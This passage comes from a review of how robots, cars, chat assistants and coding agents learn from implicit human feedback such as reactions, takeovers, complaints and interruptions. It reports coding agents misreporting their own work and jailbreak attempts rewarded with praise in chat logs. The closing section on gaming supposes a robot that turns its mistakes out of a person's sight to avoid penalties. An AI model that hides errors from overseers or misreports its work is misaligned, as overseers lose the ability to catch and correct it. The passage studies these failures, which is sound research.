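*Q-OIL*'s tests used a two-armed robot. The researchers first trained a large model on 25 demonstrations per task and then froze it. A small second network learned to adjust the robot's movements while a person supervised. The comparison system was the same except that it had no bonus for corrections.

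| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with the bonus | Steps under human control, without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% of 30 trials | 50% of 30 trials | 25.2% and 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 30% of 10 trials | 70% of 10 trials | 23.8% and 10.7% |

Both systems improved on the frozen model at the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the test tube. The bonus mattered for the harder second part. The difference on the backpack task is too large to be explained by chance in the test trials, but the figures appear to come from one training run per method, and another run could have given a different result. The coffee result could easily be due to chance, since there were ten trials.

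Even here, people had to demonstrate the task before anyone could correct the robot. HIL-SERL needed 20 to 30 demonstrations, and *ReF-HIL* (2026), a later method tested on five real tasks, started with 20. Among the robots that real people supervised, only the mobile robots and the simulated cars learned from takeovers without a demonstration first, and both had only two controls, steering and either speed or acceleration. Cai and colleagues also trained simulated arms without prior demonstrations, but a trained policy supervised them instead of a person. An arm that moves at random may almost never get close enough to success for a person's short correction to help, so demonstrations remain the practical way to get it started.

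## Field observation: public robots, cars and chat assistants

Field studies record how people react to a machine's mistakes in a hallway, a car or a chat window, where they have other things to do and can look away or leave. In most of the experiments so far, people knew that their job was to watch or supervise a machine.

### Three weeks with a coffee robot

Stiber and colleagues ran their coffee-making robot near a seating area in a university building, six hours a day for about three weeks. People ordered on a touch screen, and an arm loaded a capsule, placed a cup, pressed the button and delivered the drink. No researcher stood by. The robot sometimes made one of four programmed mistakes, such as leaving out the capsule, and then fixed it so that customers got their drink. It also made unplanned mistakes, which it didn't fix.

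The recordings cover 49 people and 39 completed orders, 13 of them placed by groups. The robot made 43 errors across 25 of the orders, and people visibly reacted to 42 of them (97.67 per cent). This is good evidence that people react openly even to a machine with no face or voice. However, the coders knew when each error began and looked for a reaction after it, so a detector would not necessarily catch 98 per cent of errors. There is no matching figure for how often the coders would have found an apparent reaction after a randomly chosen correct action.

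On average, the reaction began 18.8 seconds after the person could first have recognised the error. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average and many people responded sooner. Still, the delay is a serious problem for credit assignment. Deep TAMER's rule for button presses assumes a delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds, so it would give no weight to an action that ended 18 seconds before the reaction and would attribute the reaction to whatever the robot was doing in those last few seconds.

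Uncorrected errors make this worse. In one case the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, mimed putting it in the machine, closed the lid and brewed a cup of hot water. People reacted again as the consequences unfolded for 14 of the 22 errors that the robot didn't fix immediately. A learner that attributed these reactions to the most recent action would penalize brewing, which is the right step when there is a capsule in the machine. Speech can prevent this mistake by identifying the step that went wrong, as when a customer said "He dropped the K cup." People volunteered this kind of information for 25 of the 43 errors.

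### What a smile is worth

The researchers counted how often people showed each behaviour in response to errors and at other times:

| Behaviour | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

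The two columns have different denominators because errors are separate events, while correct operation is continuous. For each error, the researchers recorded whether the person smiled, and one interaction could contain up to four errors. Correct operation had no such events to count, so they recorded whether the behaviour occurred at any point in the rest of the interaction.

Smiles may therefore still help to detect errors, even though the figures of 60 and 62 per cent are so close. An interaction lasted 5.4 minutes on average, which leaves plenty of time for a smile. If those smiles came at random moments, only about 8 per cent of 28-second stretches would contain one. The average delay and the initial reaction together lasted roughly 28 seconds, so a smile would be about seven times as likely after an error as in an ordinary stretch of the same length. Real smiles probably come in clusters,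 for instance when the coffee arrives, so the true ratio could be quite different, and it can't be worked out from the published percentages.

Grimaces are easier to interpret. They followed nine errors and never occurred at other times, so a grimace was a reliable sign of an error in this sample. But a robot that relied on grimaces would miss four out of five errors. Physical help also occurred only after errors, and it was twice as common.

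But help sometimes caused errors. The robot couldn't detect that someone had helped, and some people did the wrong thing without realising it. The researchers counted the resulting mistakes as the robot's. A robot that learned from the reactions to these mistakes might stop doing something that works when nobody interferes.

People also objected to actions that were correct. The robot took two cups so that a full one wouldn't be too hot to hold, and some customers thought this was a mistake. If the robot learned from their reactions, it might start serving coffee in a single cup.

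### Groups, phones and return visits

People in groups explained errors far more often than people on their own. Groups volunteered information about 22 of the 23 errors they saw, while single customers did so for 3 of 20. Groups produced 2.8 informative sentences a minute, compared with 0.2 for single customers, but also 4.2 irrelevant ones, compared with 0.1. A robot listening to a group would get far more help, but it would first have to work out which sentences were relevant.

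Every member of every group reacted to errors, but these reactions may not be independent, because people also react to each other. If one person gasps and three friends look up and laugh, the robot has perhaps one piece of evidence, not four. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several people share, which makes sense only if the system can account for people's influence on each other.

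Phones interfered because people used them for something else in 38 per cent of interactions and filmed the robot in 44 per cent, often with the phone in front of their face. Filming was partly a novelty effect, since five of the seven people who came back stopped filming. Three of the seven also paid less attention on later visits. They walked away, looked at their phones or read the consent form while the robot worked, so their silence was weaker evidence that the coffee-making was going well.

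Three of the returning customers reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. As the theory of surprise predicts, success can surprise people too, so a decoder that treated surprise as error would penalize the robot for improving. Three people are too few to estimate how common such reactions are, but they show that the reactions occur outside the laboratory.

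A public robot can also ask passers-by whether its actions succeeded. In *SAIL*, Short, Allevato and Thomaz put a robot arm in the atrium of a university building, where it tried new ways of placing a block in a bowl and tipping it out again. Over six sessions of up to an hour each, passers-by labelled 163 of its 496 actions, 95 as successes and 68 as failures. The unlabelled actions include those that nobody was there to see, so their share isn't a refusal rate. The labels were much sparser than the coffee customers' reactions, but each one referred to a known action and had a known meaning.

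### When a driver takes over

A car's log can show exactly when a person took over and how they then steered and braked, but not why they did it. Drivers may take over because the car is about to hit something, or because they want a different exit, dislike how closely it follows the car in front, or feel nervous near a school. Only some of these takeovers correct an error, and some reflect preferences that another driver wouldn't share.

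Takeovers for ordinary reasons can easily outnumber those for serious ones. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 80 per cent of them, but also takes over for convenience once every 100 miles. Only about 7 per cent of takeovers would follow a dangerous mistake. An algorithm that penalized the car's last action before each takeover would mostly learn the driver's habits.

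Professional test drivers have fewer personal reasons to intervene, and California has published data on them for years. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the latest reports from companies that test self-driving cars on public roads. The reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. They list each "disengagement", when the safety driver took control "due to a technology failure or other concern", and describe where and under what conditions it happened.

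The phrase "other concern" covers disengagements caused by a driver's caution as well as those caused by a fault in the car. A company that tells its drivers to step in at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the cars are identical. The California DMV warns that the reports aren't designed for comparing companies.

The reports also leave out much driving. Companies don't have to report disengagements in services that run under a deployment permit, the stage after testing. They also don't have to report those from simulations, private roads, testing in other states, or tests of driver-assistance systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale, in which the person remains responsible for watching the road. The reports therefore contain almost no information about why ordinary drivers take over from the systems in their own cars.

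Changes within one company are somewhat more informative, but they still need explaining. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog points out that Nuro, a self-driving car company, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Disengagements rose from 103 to 244 while mileage fell by a quarter, so chance can't explain the change. But the totals alone don't show whether the cars got worse or whether Nuro tested them on harder roads, tried new software or told its drivers to be more careful.

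Claims Journal (2020) reported that companies testing the technology also questioned the value of disengagement data, at a time when Waymo averaged 13,219 miles between disengagements. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) had called the measure "a messy statistic" because teams reported different things. In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing it with more specific measures, including crashes, traffic violations, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Sensors can measure hard braking without any information about the driver's thinking. A braking event would count if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

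The developers criticize disengagements as a public measure of safety, but the same events may still be useful for training, because a company's own logs can include what the car saw and what the driver did next. Even with perfect logs, nobody knows whether the car would have recovered without the takeover, although a simulation can give an estimate. Takeovers also become rare as cars improve. At 30 miles per hour, a car would take more than 21 hours to drive 646 miles and about 440 hours to drive the distance in Waymo's 2020 figure.

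### Complaints in chat logs

Chat assistants produce far more data. People who get a bad answer often say so, rephrase the question or explain what they wanted. They do this to get a better answer, and few are thinking about how it might train the next model. Unlike a grimace, a complaint can also include the correction.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 English conversations from a large public collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M. They found feedback in 77 of them, with 101 instances in total:

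| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something the answer should have included | 24 |
| Said the answer was wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| Said the answer was wrong without saying how to fix it | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the assistant | 9 |

Complaints outnumber praise by ten to one, probably because a complaint, unlike thanks, can get the user a better answer. Silence is therefore even harder to interpret in chat than with a robot, since a user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up.

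The researchers then had a language model search for feedback automatically. In the conversations they had read themselves, it marked 134 passages and was right about 58, missing 43 of the 101 real instances. More than half of its marks were wrong, although many of the mistakes were debatable. It almost never confused praise with complaint. It marked about 174,000 examples in the whole collection.

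To test whether the examples were useful, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained versions in 69 to 82 per cent of cases. But the untrained versions had only learned to continue text, so almost any training on conversations would help them. A fairer test compared training on praised answers with training on randomly chosen conversations. With the largest model, three automatic judges preferred the version trained on praised answers 70, 72 and 78 per cent of the time, and the version trained on random conversations 64, 68 and 75 per cent of the time. Selecting for praise therefore added about 3 to 6 points, and further training that included complaints added another 1 to 4.

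### Can a model learn from the complaints?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less optimistic. They used the same collection and another called WildChat, whose users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to an assistant. In the first collection, much of the praise came from users who were trying to get the assistant to break its safety rules and were encouraging it to continue, so training a model to repeat praised answers would make it easier to misuse.

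Liu and colleagues then looked at what users had said in their complaints. They had a stronger model write new answers to requests where the first answer had drawn a complaint. In one version the stronger model saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better.

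| Source of conversations | Model | MT-Bench, without and with the complaint | WildBench, without and with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 and 6.68 | 28.7 and 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 and 5.86 | 49.0 and 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 and 6.86 | 28.0 and 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 and 6.32 | 51.7 and 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four scores on the short questions and lowered all four on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

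This is plausible because the model learned to give the improved answer in response to the original request, before anyone had complained. That is sensible if the complaint was that a chart had no axis labels, since most people want them. But if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model would learn to give vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta.

Such cases are common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to sort complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who makes the same request. The model classified only 48 per cent that way, and a human checker agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of its classifications. The other 52 per cent of complaints may be useful for learning what one user likes, but they aren't evidence of an error, and Liu's team did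 not filter them out.

The 2026 paper also argues that earlier tests underestimated feedback because the automatic judges were biased against it. To check this, the researchers had a model insert a known error into each of a set of good answers. For example, it changed a database command that deleted inactive users into one that deleted every user. Two other models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of help. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

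| What the model knew | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there was an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

An error-related potential or a bare takeover gives roughly the information in the second row, and a correction gives the information in the last. For the smaller model, knowing only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. Real signals would do worse, because these included no false alarms and always referred to the right answer.

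The researchers then picked out the cases where only the model with full feedback had fixed the error, and asked a strong language model which answer was better. For the larger model's answers, it chose the fixed one only 55 per cent of the time, and otherwise preferred the answer with the error or called it a tie. Judges seem to miss the errors that models can't find by themselves, which are the ones feedback helps with most.

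With real conversations, the judge chose the supposedly fixed answer even less often, 34 per cent of the time for the larger model. This is weaker evidence because nobody knew for certain what the errors were. A language model decided whether each answer had dealt with the complaint, and it agreed poorly with a human checker (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This test also favours feedback almost by definition, because an answer written in response to a complaint is likely to address it.

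The dispute is only partly resolved. Complaints clearly help a model revise an answer, and some automatic judges don't detect the improvement. But the 2026 experiments didn't train any models. Judge bias also doesn't easily account for Liu's results, because the same judge scored both sets of questions and the scores moved in opposite directions.

### Interrupting a coding agent

Coding agents edit files and run commands for minutes at a time, so their users can interrupt them as well as complain afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, and after about 46 per cent of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. These users were early adopters working on public projects, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

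Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports similar rates of interruption for its agent Claude Code. New users interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference to how people supervise the agent. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they want to redirect it. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent made more errors. The two groups may also differ because people who dislike the agent stop using it early.

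Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they already had enough help (7 per cent), wanted to do the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their minds about the task (5 per cent). These last three reasons don't involve a mistake, and together they account for 19 per cent of interruptions. A learner that penalized the agent's last action after every interruption would therefore sometimes penalize it when it had already given enough help.

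Users also often complain about problems other than faulty code. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a user pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of these episodes, misunderstood what the user wanted in 27 per cent and misreported its own work in 23 per cent. Only 18 per cent involved faulty code. An episode could have more than one label. Automatic tests would miss many of these problems, which is a good reason to learn from users.

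A language model first proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second check rejected almost half of them, often because the first model had marked something the agent did as a problem although the user had shown no sign of minding. After the second check, human reviewers judged 93 per cent of a sample to be genuine.

### The errors nobody objects to

Logs and recordings show how people behave when nobody has asked them to teach, which no laboratory study can fully reproduce. They show much less about errors that people miss. Tang and colleagues count a problem only if the user objects to it in the conversation, so their data also excludes cases where a programmer deletes the agent's code and rewrites it without objecting.

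Baumann and colleagues could see some of this silent rejection because they also had the code that users saved. Only 59 per cent of the code the agents wrote survived. Users left out much of the rest without comment, which couldn't be detected from the conversation alone.

They also found errors that users had apparently accepted. A code scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the work. Yet users pushed back about equally often in both. Such scanners make mistakes, and the two kinds of session may have involved different projects. But the comparison suggests that complaint rates are a poor guide to this kind of error, and that training an agent only on complaints would do little to make its code safer.

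The coffee robot's total of 43 errors has the same limitation, because coders could count only what they could see on video. If the robot had made a coffee at the wrong strength and nobody noticed, the error would be missing from both the reactions and the total.

None of these observational studies trained an agent on the recorded reactions and compared it with one trained another way. The experiments with chat logs did compare training methods, but they used old conversations, so the users could not react to the improved model's new mistakes.

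### Where the law forbids reading emotions

The EU's AI Act also restricts the use of some of these signals. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban seems to cover both university hallways and factory floors. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but a company selling coffee in a university hallway couldn't rely on that exemption.

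The Act's introductory text counts surprise, satisfaction and amusement as emotions, but not physical states such as pain or tiredness. It also allows a system to detect an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, as long as the system doesn't use it to infer an emotion. It is unclear whether this allows a detector that infers a probable robot error directly from a frown. A developer could argue that the detector estimates something about the robot, not the person. That argument would be much harder to make if the detector first classified the person as surprised or frustrated.

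The safety exception might cover a robot arm that stops when a nearby worker looks alarmed. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets safety as the protection of life and health, so using the same camera to teach the arm to sort parts faster would probably not qualify. Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and whoever runs the system must tell people about it.

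The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. That definition appears broad enough to include EEG, but it doesn't cover the wording of a typed complaint. A robot can also detect a hand on its controls without inferring an emotion.

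## Side-by-side experiments with labels, comparisons and demonstrations

A person with one hour to train an agent could watch it while wearing an EEG cap, press a key after each move, choose between pairs of clips, or perform the task themselves. An experiment to find the best use of that hour would give each kind of feedback to the same learning program, on the same task, for the same amount of human time. Many experiments instead equalize the number of feedback events, which usually favours demonstrations because each one contains more information and takes more work. Results also depend on how noisy each kind of feedback is, and simulated people can be equally reliable at giving every kind, which is rarely true of real people.

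### Key presses against brain responses

Xu and colleagues, who used decoded EEG to speed up learning in grid games, also tested whether people could label moves by hand. They recruited anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to watch an agent move through a maze. Workers pressed one key for a correct move and another for a wrong one. The agent was right 80 per cent of the time and played at three speeds. The researchers received 281 responses, then dropped people who had labelled fewer than half of the moves.

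| Time per move | People dropped | Wrong moves caught, everyone | Wrong moves caught, after dropping | Correct moves recognised, after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 22 of 87 | 41.5% | 53.4% | 74.1% |
| 1.0 second | 28 of 91 | 38.8% | 52.6% | 69.8% |
| 0.5 seconds | 44 of 103 | 14.1% | 21.6% | 56.4% |

In the maze game, the EEG decoder correctly identified 73 per cent of wrong moves and 70 per cent of correct ones. The experiment is too uneven to support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that ErrPs beat manual labels on accuracy, delay and comfort.

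The EEG came from different people, who were tested in a laboratory. The text gives their number as five, but the table of accuracies lists twelve. The online workers had much less reason to pay attention, and the paper mentions no bonus for accurate labels. If the published figures are simple averages over people, the 22 workers dropped from the slowest game correctly labelled only about 6 per cent of wrong moves and 5 per cent of correct ones. Random key presses would have labelled half of each correctly, so these workers must have left most moves unlabelled, and the researchers must have counted the blanks as mistakes.

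The remaining workers probably left blanks too. If they skipped 15 per cent of moves, they would have been right about 63 per cent of the wrong moves they did label and 87 per cent of the correct ones. Their balanced accuracy would then be 75 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if blanks count as mistakes and about 72 per cent for the EEG. The 15 per cent is only an illustration, but the ranking could go either way. A learner doesn't have to treat a blank as a mistake. TAMER, the early button-press method, makes no update when a move is left blank.

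Reaction time also complicates the result for the fastest game. In the slowest game, people took 0.54 seconds on average to press the key for a wrong move. The fastest game made two moves a second, so a press with that delay would be recorded against the next move, which is usually correct. The average recorded delay in the fastest game was only 0.2 seconds, which suggests that many presses were late responses to the previous move. A rule that allows for human delay, like Deep TAMER's, might match some of them to the right move. The EEG sessions used only the slowest speed, so they can't show whether a decoder would have done better in the fastest game.

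The claims about delay and comfort are even weaker. The decoder needed 0.8 seconds of EEG for each move, so its output probably arrived later than the average key press. The online workers rated their comfort at 5.4 out of 7 in the slowest game and 3.9 in the fastest, but the paper gives no comfort ratings from the people who wore the cap.

Xu and colleagues also never trained an agent on the key presses, so there is no speed-up from manual labels to compare with their 2.25-fold speed-up from EEG. A fair test would collect both EEG and key presses from the same people in the same room, then train one agent on each set of labels.

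### A person's own actions as feedback

People who share a task with a robot also reveal what they want by how they do their own part. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot arm that passed ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. The robot knew which toppings belonged on the pizza but had to learn the person's preferences about the order of ingredients and how many could be on the table at once.

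Their method, PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback), assumes that the same preferences apply to both partners. The probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\big[R_{\text{goal}}(s,a) + \kappa\, w^\top \phi(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here $R_{\text{goal}}$ rewards progress on the pizza, φ describes eight features of an action, $w$ contains the person's unknown weights for those features, and κ sets how much preferences count. Suppose cheese and sauce are both on the table and the person reaches for the cheese. If β is 1 and following the preferred order is worth 1 point, that choice favours "cheese first" over "sauce first" by 2.7 to one, even though the person hasn't reacted to the robot.

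The explicit feedback came from two buttons. Pressing "acceptable" ranks the robot's action above every other action it could have taken. Pressing "unacceptable" indicates only that some other action would have been better, and an ErrP can convey little more than that.

In simulation, the robot's error in estimating the weights after ten pizzas averaged 0.25 with buttons alone, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.15 with both. One setting, in which the robot treated perfectly accurate presses as nearly random, raised the average error with buttons alone. In the other two settings, the error was about 0.16 with buttons alone and 0.08 to 0.09 with both, so combining the signals still helped. The combined learner also received twice as many signals, because the simulated person pressed a button at every step.

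Twenty-one real people then made three pizzas each. The researchers ran all three versions of the method on the same recordings, so the participants and the time they spent were the same for each version. The last column shows how often a robot following the learned preferences would choose a worse action than the best available.

| Feedback | Error in the weights | Actions that conflict with the person's preferences |
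|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Person's own actions only | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The overall effect of feedback type on the weights was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and adding buttons to actions slightly worsened the conflict rate. People's ordinary work was at least as informative as their button presses, even though a second robot reminded them to press, and this may be the more useful result. The researchers don't report that the presses were wrong, so the buttons may have been weak simply because people used them less often than they moved ingredients.

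PIE's result supports using implicit feedback in general, but not reading winces or brain responses, since PIE used neither. The result also depends on the person wanting the robot to work the way they do. Someone who is happy to clutter the table might still want the robot to hand over one ingredient at a time.

### Ten thousand of each kind

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes a much larger comparison, with simulated feedback on ten control tasks such as robot walking and motorway driving. The researchers generated six kinds of feedback, with 10,000 items of each. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were scores for groups of similar situations, instead of clips, and choices between two such groups. For each kind, they trained a network to predict reward and then trained an agent on its predictions.

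No kind of feedback did best on every task. The scores and choices for groups of situations generally did best, but demonstrations did best on a swimming task. At least one other kind of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. With fewer items of feedback, comparisons lost relatively little performance, while ratings and group scores lost more. These results are evidence against treating comparisons as the obvious default, but group scores would be hard to collect from real people, who would have to judge thousands of abstract clusters.

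Equal numbers of comparisons and demonstrations would also take people very different amounts of time. If a comparison took ten seconds and a demonstration thirty, 10,000 comparisons would take about 28 hours and 10,000 demonstrations about 83. The simulation also made comparisons easier than usual because it left out pairs of clips with nearly equal rewards.

The researchers tried to add a comparable amount of noise to each kind of feedback. For comparisons, the noise mostly reversed the answers to close pairs, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate slips and misunderstandings. For demonstrations, they altered the states and actions after recording them. This differs from a real error, where a demonstrator who knocks over a cup has to continue with the cup on its side.

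Corrections and demonstrations came from the same expert recordings. A recording was treated as better than random behaviour when used as a demonstration, and as better than the agent's own attempt from the same starting point when used as a correction. The simulation kept a correction only if it improved on the agent's attempt, whereas real people's corrections in *Q-OIL* were often worse than what the robot was about to do. Even with this advantage, corrections were the weakest kind of feedback in a preliminary test on one running task. Every combination of two kinds that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone.

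Averaging the rewards predicted from all six kinds of feedback was less reliable. It matched the best single kind on the running task, but did no better than the average single kind on a walking task.

The experiment also suggests that a learned reward's accuracy score can be a poor guide to how well an agent trained on it will perform. In one task, the learned rewards agreed closely with the true reward, yet the agents performed poorly. In another, a reward learned from demonstrations agreed much less closely with the true reward, but the agent trained on it was nearly expert.

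### When one person is good at one kind and bad at another

Real people make different numbers of mistakes with different kinds of feedback, so a robot needs to know how far to trust each one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tests a way to measure this. The robot first asks for feedback on practice tasks where it knows the reward $r$, and picks the value of β that best explains the person's choices $c_1, c_2, \dots$:

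$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c_i))}{\sum_{c} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}$$

For example, suppose every choice is between two options whose rewards differ by 1. Someone who picks the better clip nine times out of ten has a β of 2.2 for comparisons. If they make the better move only six times out of ten when demonstrating, their β for demonstrations is 0.41. A robot that assumes a β of 1 for both would give too little weight to the comparisons and too much to the demonstrations.

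The researchers tried this with seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons on a grid of coloured tiles worth different numbers of points. They deliberately made the demonstrations harder than the comparisons. In the demonstrations, a marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person didn't steer it. In the comparisons, people could study two routes for as long as they liked and see how many steps each route took on each colour.

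Fitting β to each person clearly improved what the robot learned from demonstrations. It made no detectable difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest improvement came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could then ask people who demonstrated badly for comparisons instead. The statistical test appears to treat the 35 trials as independent, although they came from only seven people, so the reported p-values are probably too low.

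This doesn't show that comparisons are generally the better use of someone's time. The researchers made demonstrating hard on purpose. A demonstration also lasted about four seconds at most, so a careful comparison could easily take longer. The researchers acknowledge that the method ignores time and mental effort.

Their simulations explain why poor demonstrators might still give good comparisons. A person giving a demonstration chooses among a huge number of routes, many of which reveal little about the reward. Someone who chooses almost at random will often pick one of those. In a comparison, the robot can offer two routes selected so that the person's answer would resolve some uncertainty about the reward.

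The calibration session for an ErrP decoder could supply the same measurement for brain responses. It would be harder to get for ordinary facial reactions, because people may react differently in a practice session.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2022). The robot usually learns from demonstrations first, then refines its estimate of the reward function with comparisons in a separate phase. This order fits the simulations by Jeon and colleagues.

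The order of demonstrations and comparisons matters because the robot can use what it learned from the demonstrations to choose which comparisons to ask for. If it gave too much weight to bad demonstrations, it may ask about differences that hardly matter and never ask about the ones it got wrong. The order has no direct effect on what the robot concludes from a given set of feedback, since it updates its beliefs by multiplying probabilities.

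*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* therefore calls the fixed order insufficient. In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrating but very reliable at comparing, and the robot benefited most from using the right β to choose its questions. In another, the robot overestimated people's reliability at everything and benefited most from using the right β to interpret their answers. A robot that starts with demonstrations can avoid much of the first problem by testing the person on a known task beforehand.

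### Six lessons for a robot arm

Mehta and Losey tested different mixtures of feedback with the same learning method to isolate the effect of the mixture. Fifteen simulated people taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, either low over a table or around a laptop. Each gave six pieces of feedback, such as six demonstrations, three demonstrations and three corrections, or two each of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons (rankings of the robot's attempts).

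The robot came closest to the ideal path when it received all three kinds of feedback. Corrections, alone or with demonstrations, did better than the remaining options, including demonstrations alone. Part of that advantage may come from timing, because the simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot had updated anything, while each correction responded to the robot's latest attempt. Six feedback events also don't always take the same amount of time, since a demonstration covers the whole task and a correction covers only part of it.

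Mehta and Losey then recruited 15 real people and divided them among three tasks. Each person taught the robot with four methods and gave six pieces of feedback per method. The combined method clearly outperformed two of the other three on every task, and all three on the task where the robot had to keep its distance from the person. The methods differed in both how they learned and what feedback they received, so the result can't show how much combining types of feedback contributed. People didn't rate the combined method as significantly easier to use.

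Two of the other methods let people correct just part of the robot's movement. The participants kept demonstrating the whole task instead, because after two demonstrations the robot was still far from what they wanted. A correction saves effort only when most of the movement is already right. Similarly, robot arms have usually needed demonstrations before people could usefully intervene.

The full process took about ten minutes with the combined method and more than fifteen with two of the others. People spent the extra time waiting for the robot to train, not teaching it.

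### How the five signals compare

None of these experiments tested learning from brain responses or spontaneous facial reactions against learning from comparisons or demonstrations on the same task. The evidence on interventions is better. Peng and colleagues trained mobile robots with either takeovers or about the same amount of demonstration data, and the robots trained with takeovers did much better. For the other pairings, the available figures come from different people doing different tasks.

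The table lists those figures. The signals can't be ranked by the accuracy column, because detecting an error, improving on a robot's action and performing a task well are different things. "No direct evidence" means none of the studies described so far measured the quantity.

| Signal | What one event conveys | Cost to the person | Delay | Measured accuracy | Must the agent first make a mistake? |
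|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain response | An action looked wrong or surprising, but not what to do instead | Wearing a cap, about 9 to 48 minutes of calibration, then close attention | Within about half a second of seeing the error | Balanced accuracy of 58–73% across Yasemin's 11 datasets; about 90% in the best robot experiment | Yes, or visibly begin one |
| Facial reaction | Something caused a reaction, possibly the agent | Being filmed | 18.8 seconds on average with the coffee robot | Balanced accuracy of 54% for robot mistakes in the 2024 ERR@HRI baseline, with new people | Usually, though people sometimes react to a mistake they expect |
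| Intervention | The agent was doing badly, often with a correction | Constant supervision with the controls at hand | No direct evidence in seconds; people in *Q-OIL* responded to several steps of poor progress | The correction was better than the robot's action in 52–70% of cases in *Q-OIL*, depending on the person | Usually, or stop making progress |
| Comparison | Which of two clips is better | Watching both clips; some Atari games needed about 5,500 comparisons | No direct evidence, but the answer refers to known clips | No direct evidence as a percentage; seven people chose almost perfectly on a coloured grid | No, but one clip has to be worse than the other |
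| Demonstration | One complete way to do the task | The skill and time to perform it | None, because the person's actions are the feedback | An average score of 1.91 in *Q-OIL*, where 1 matches the reference policy and higher is worse | No |

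## Gaming: avoiding the signal without avoiding the error

An agent that loses points whenever a person notices an error can score better by either avoiding errors or hiding them, and training favours whichever is easier.

Suppose the paint can robot also has to press down loose lids before it puts the cans away. It loses 0.3 points for the time it takes to press a lid, and 1 point whenever the person notices a lid it left loose. The person notices 90 per cent of the time if the gap faces them, but only 10 per cent of the time if the robot turns the gap toward the wall.

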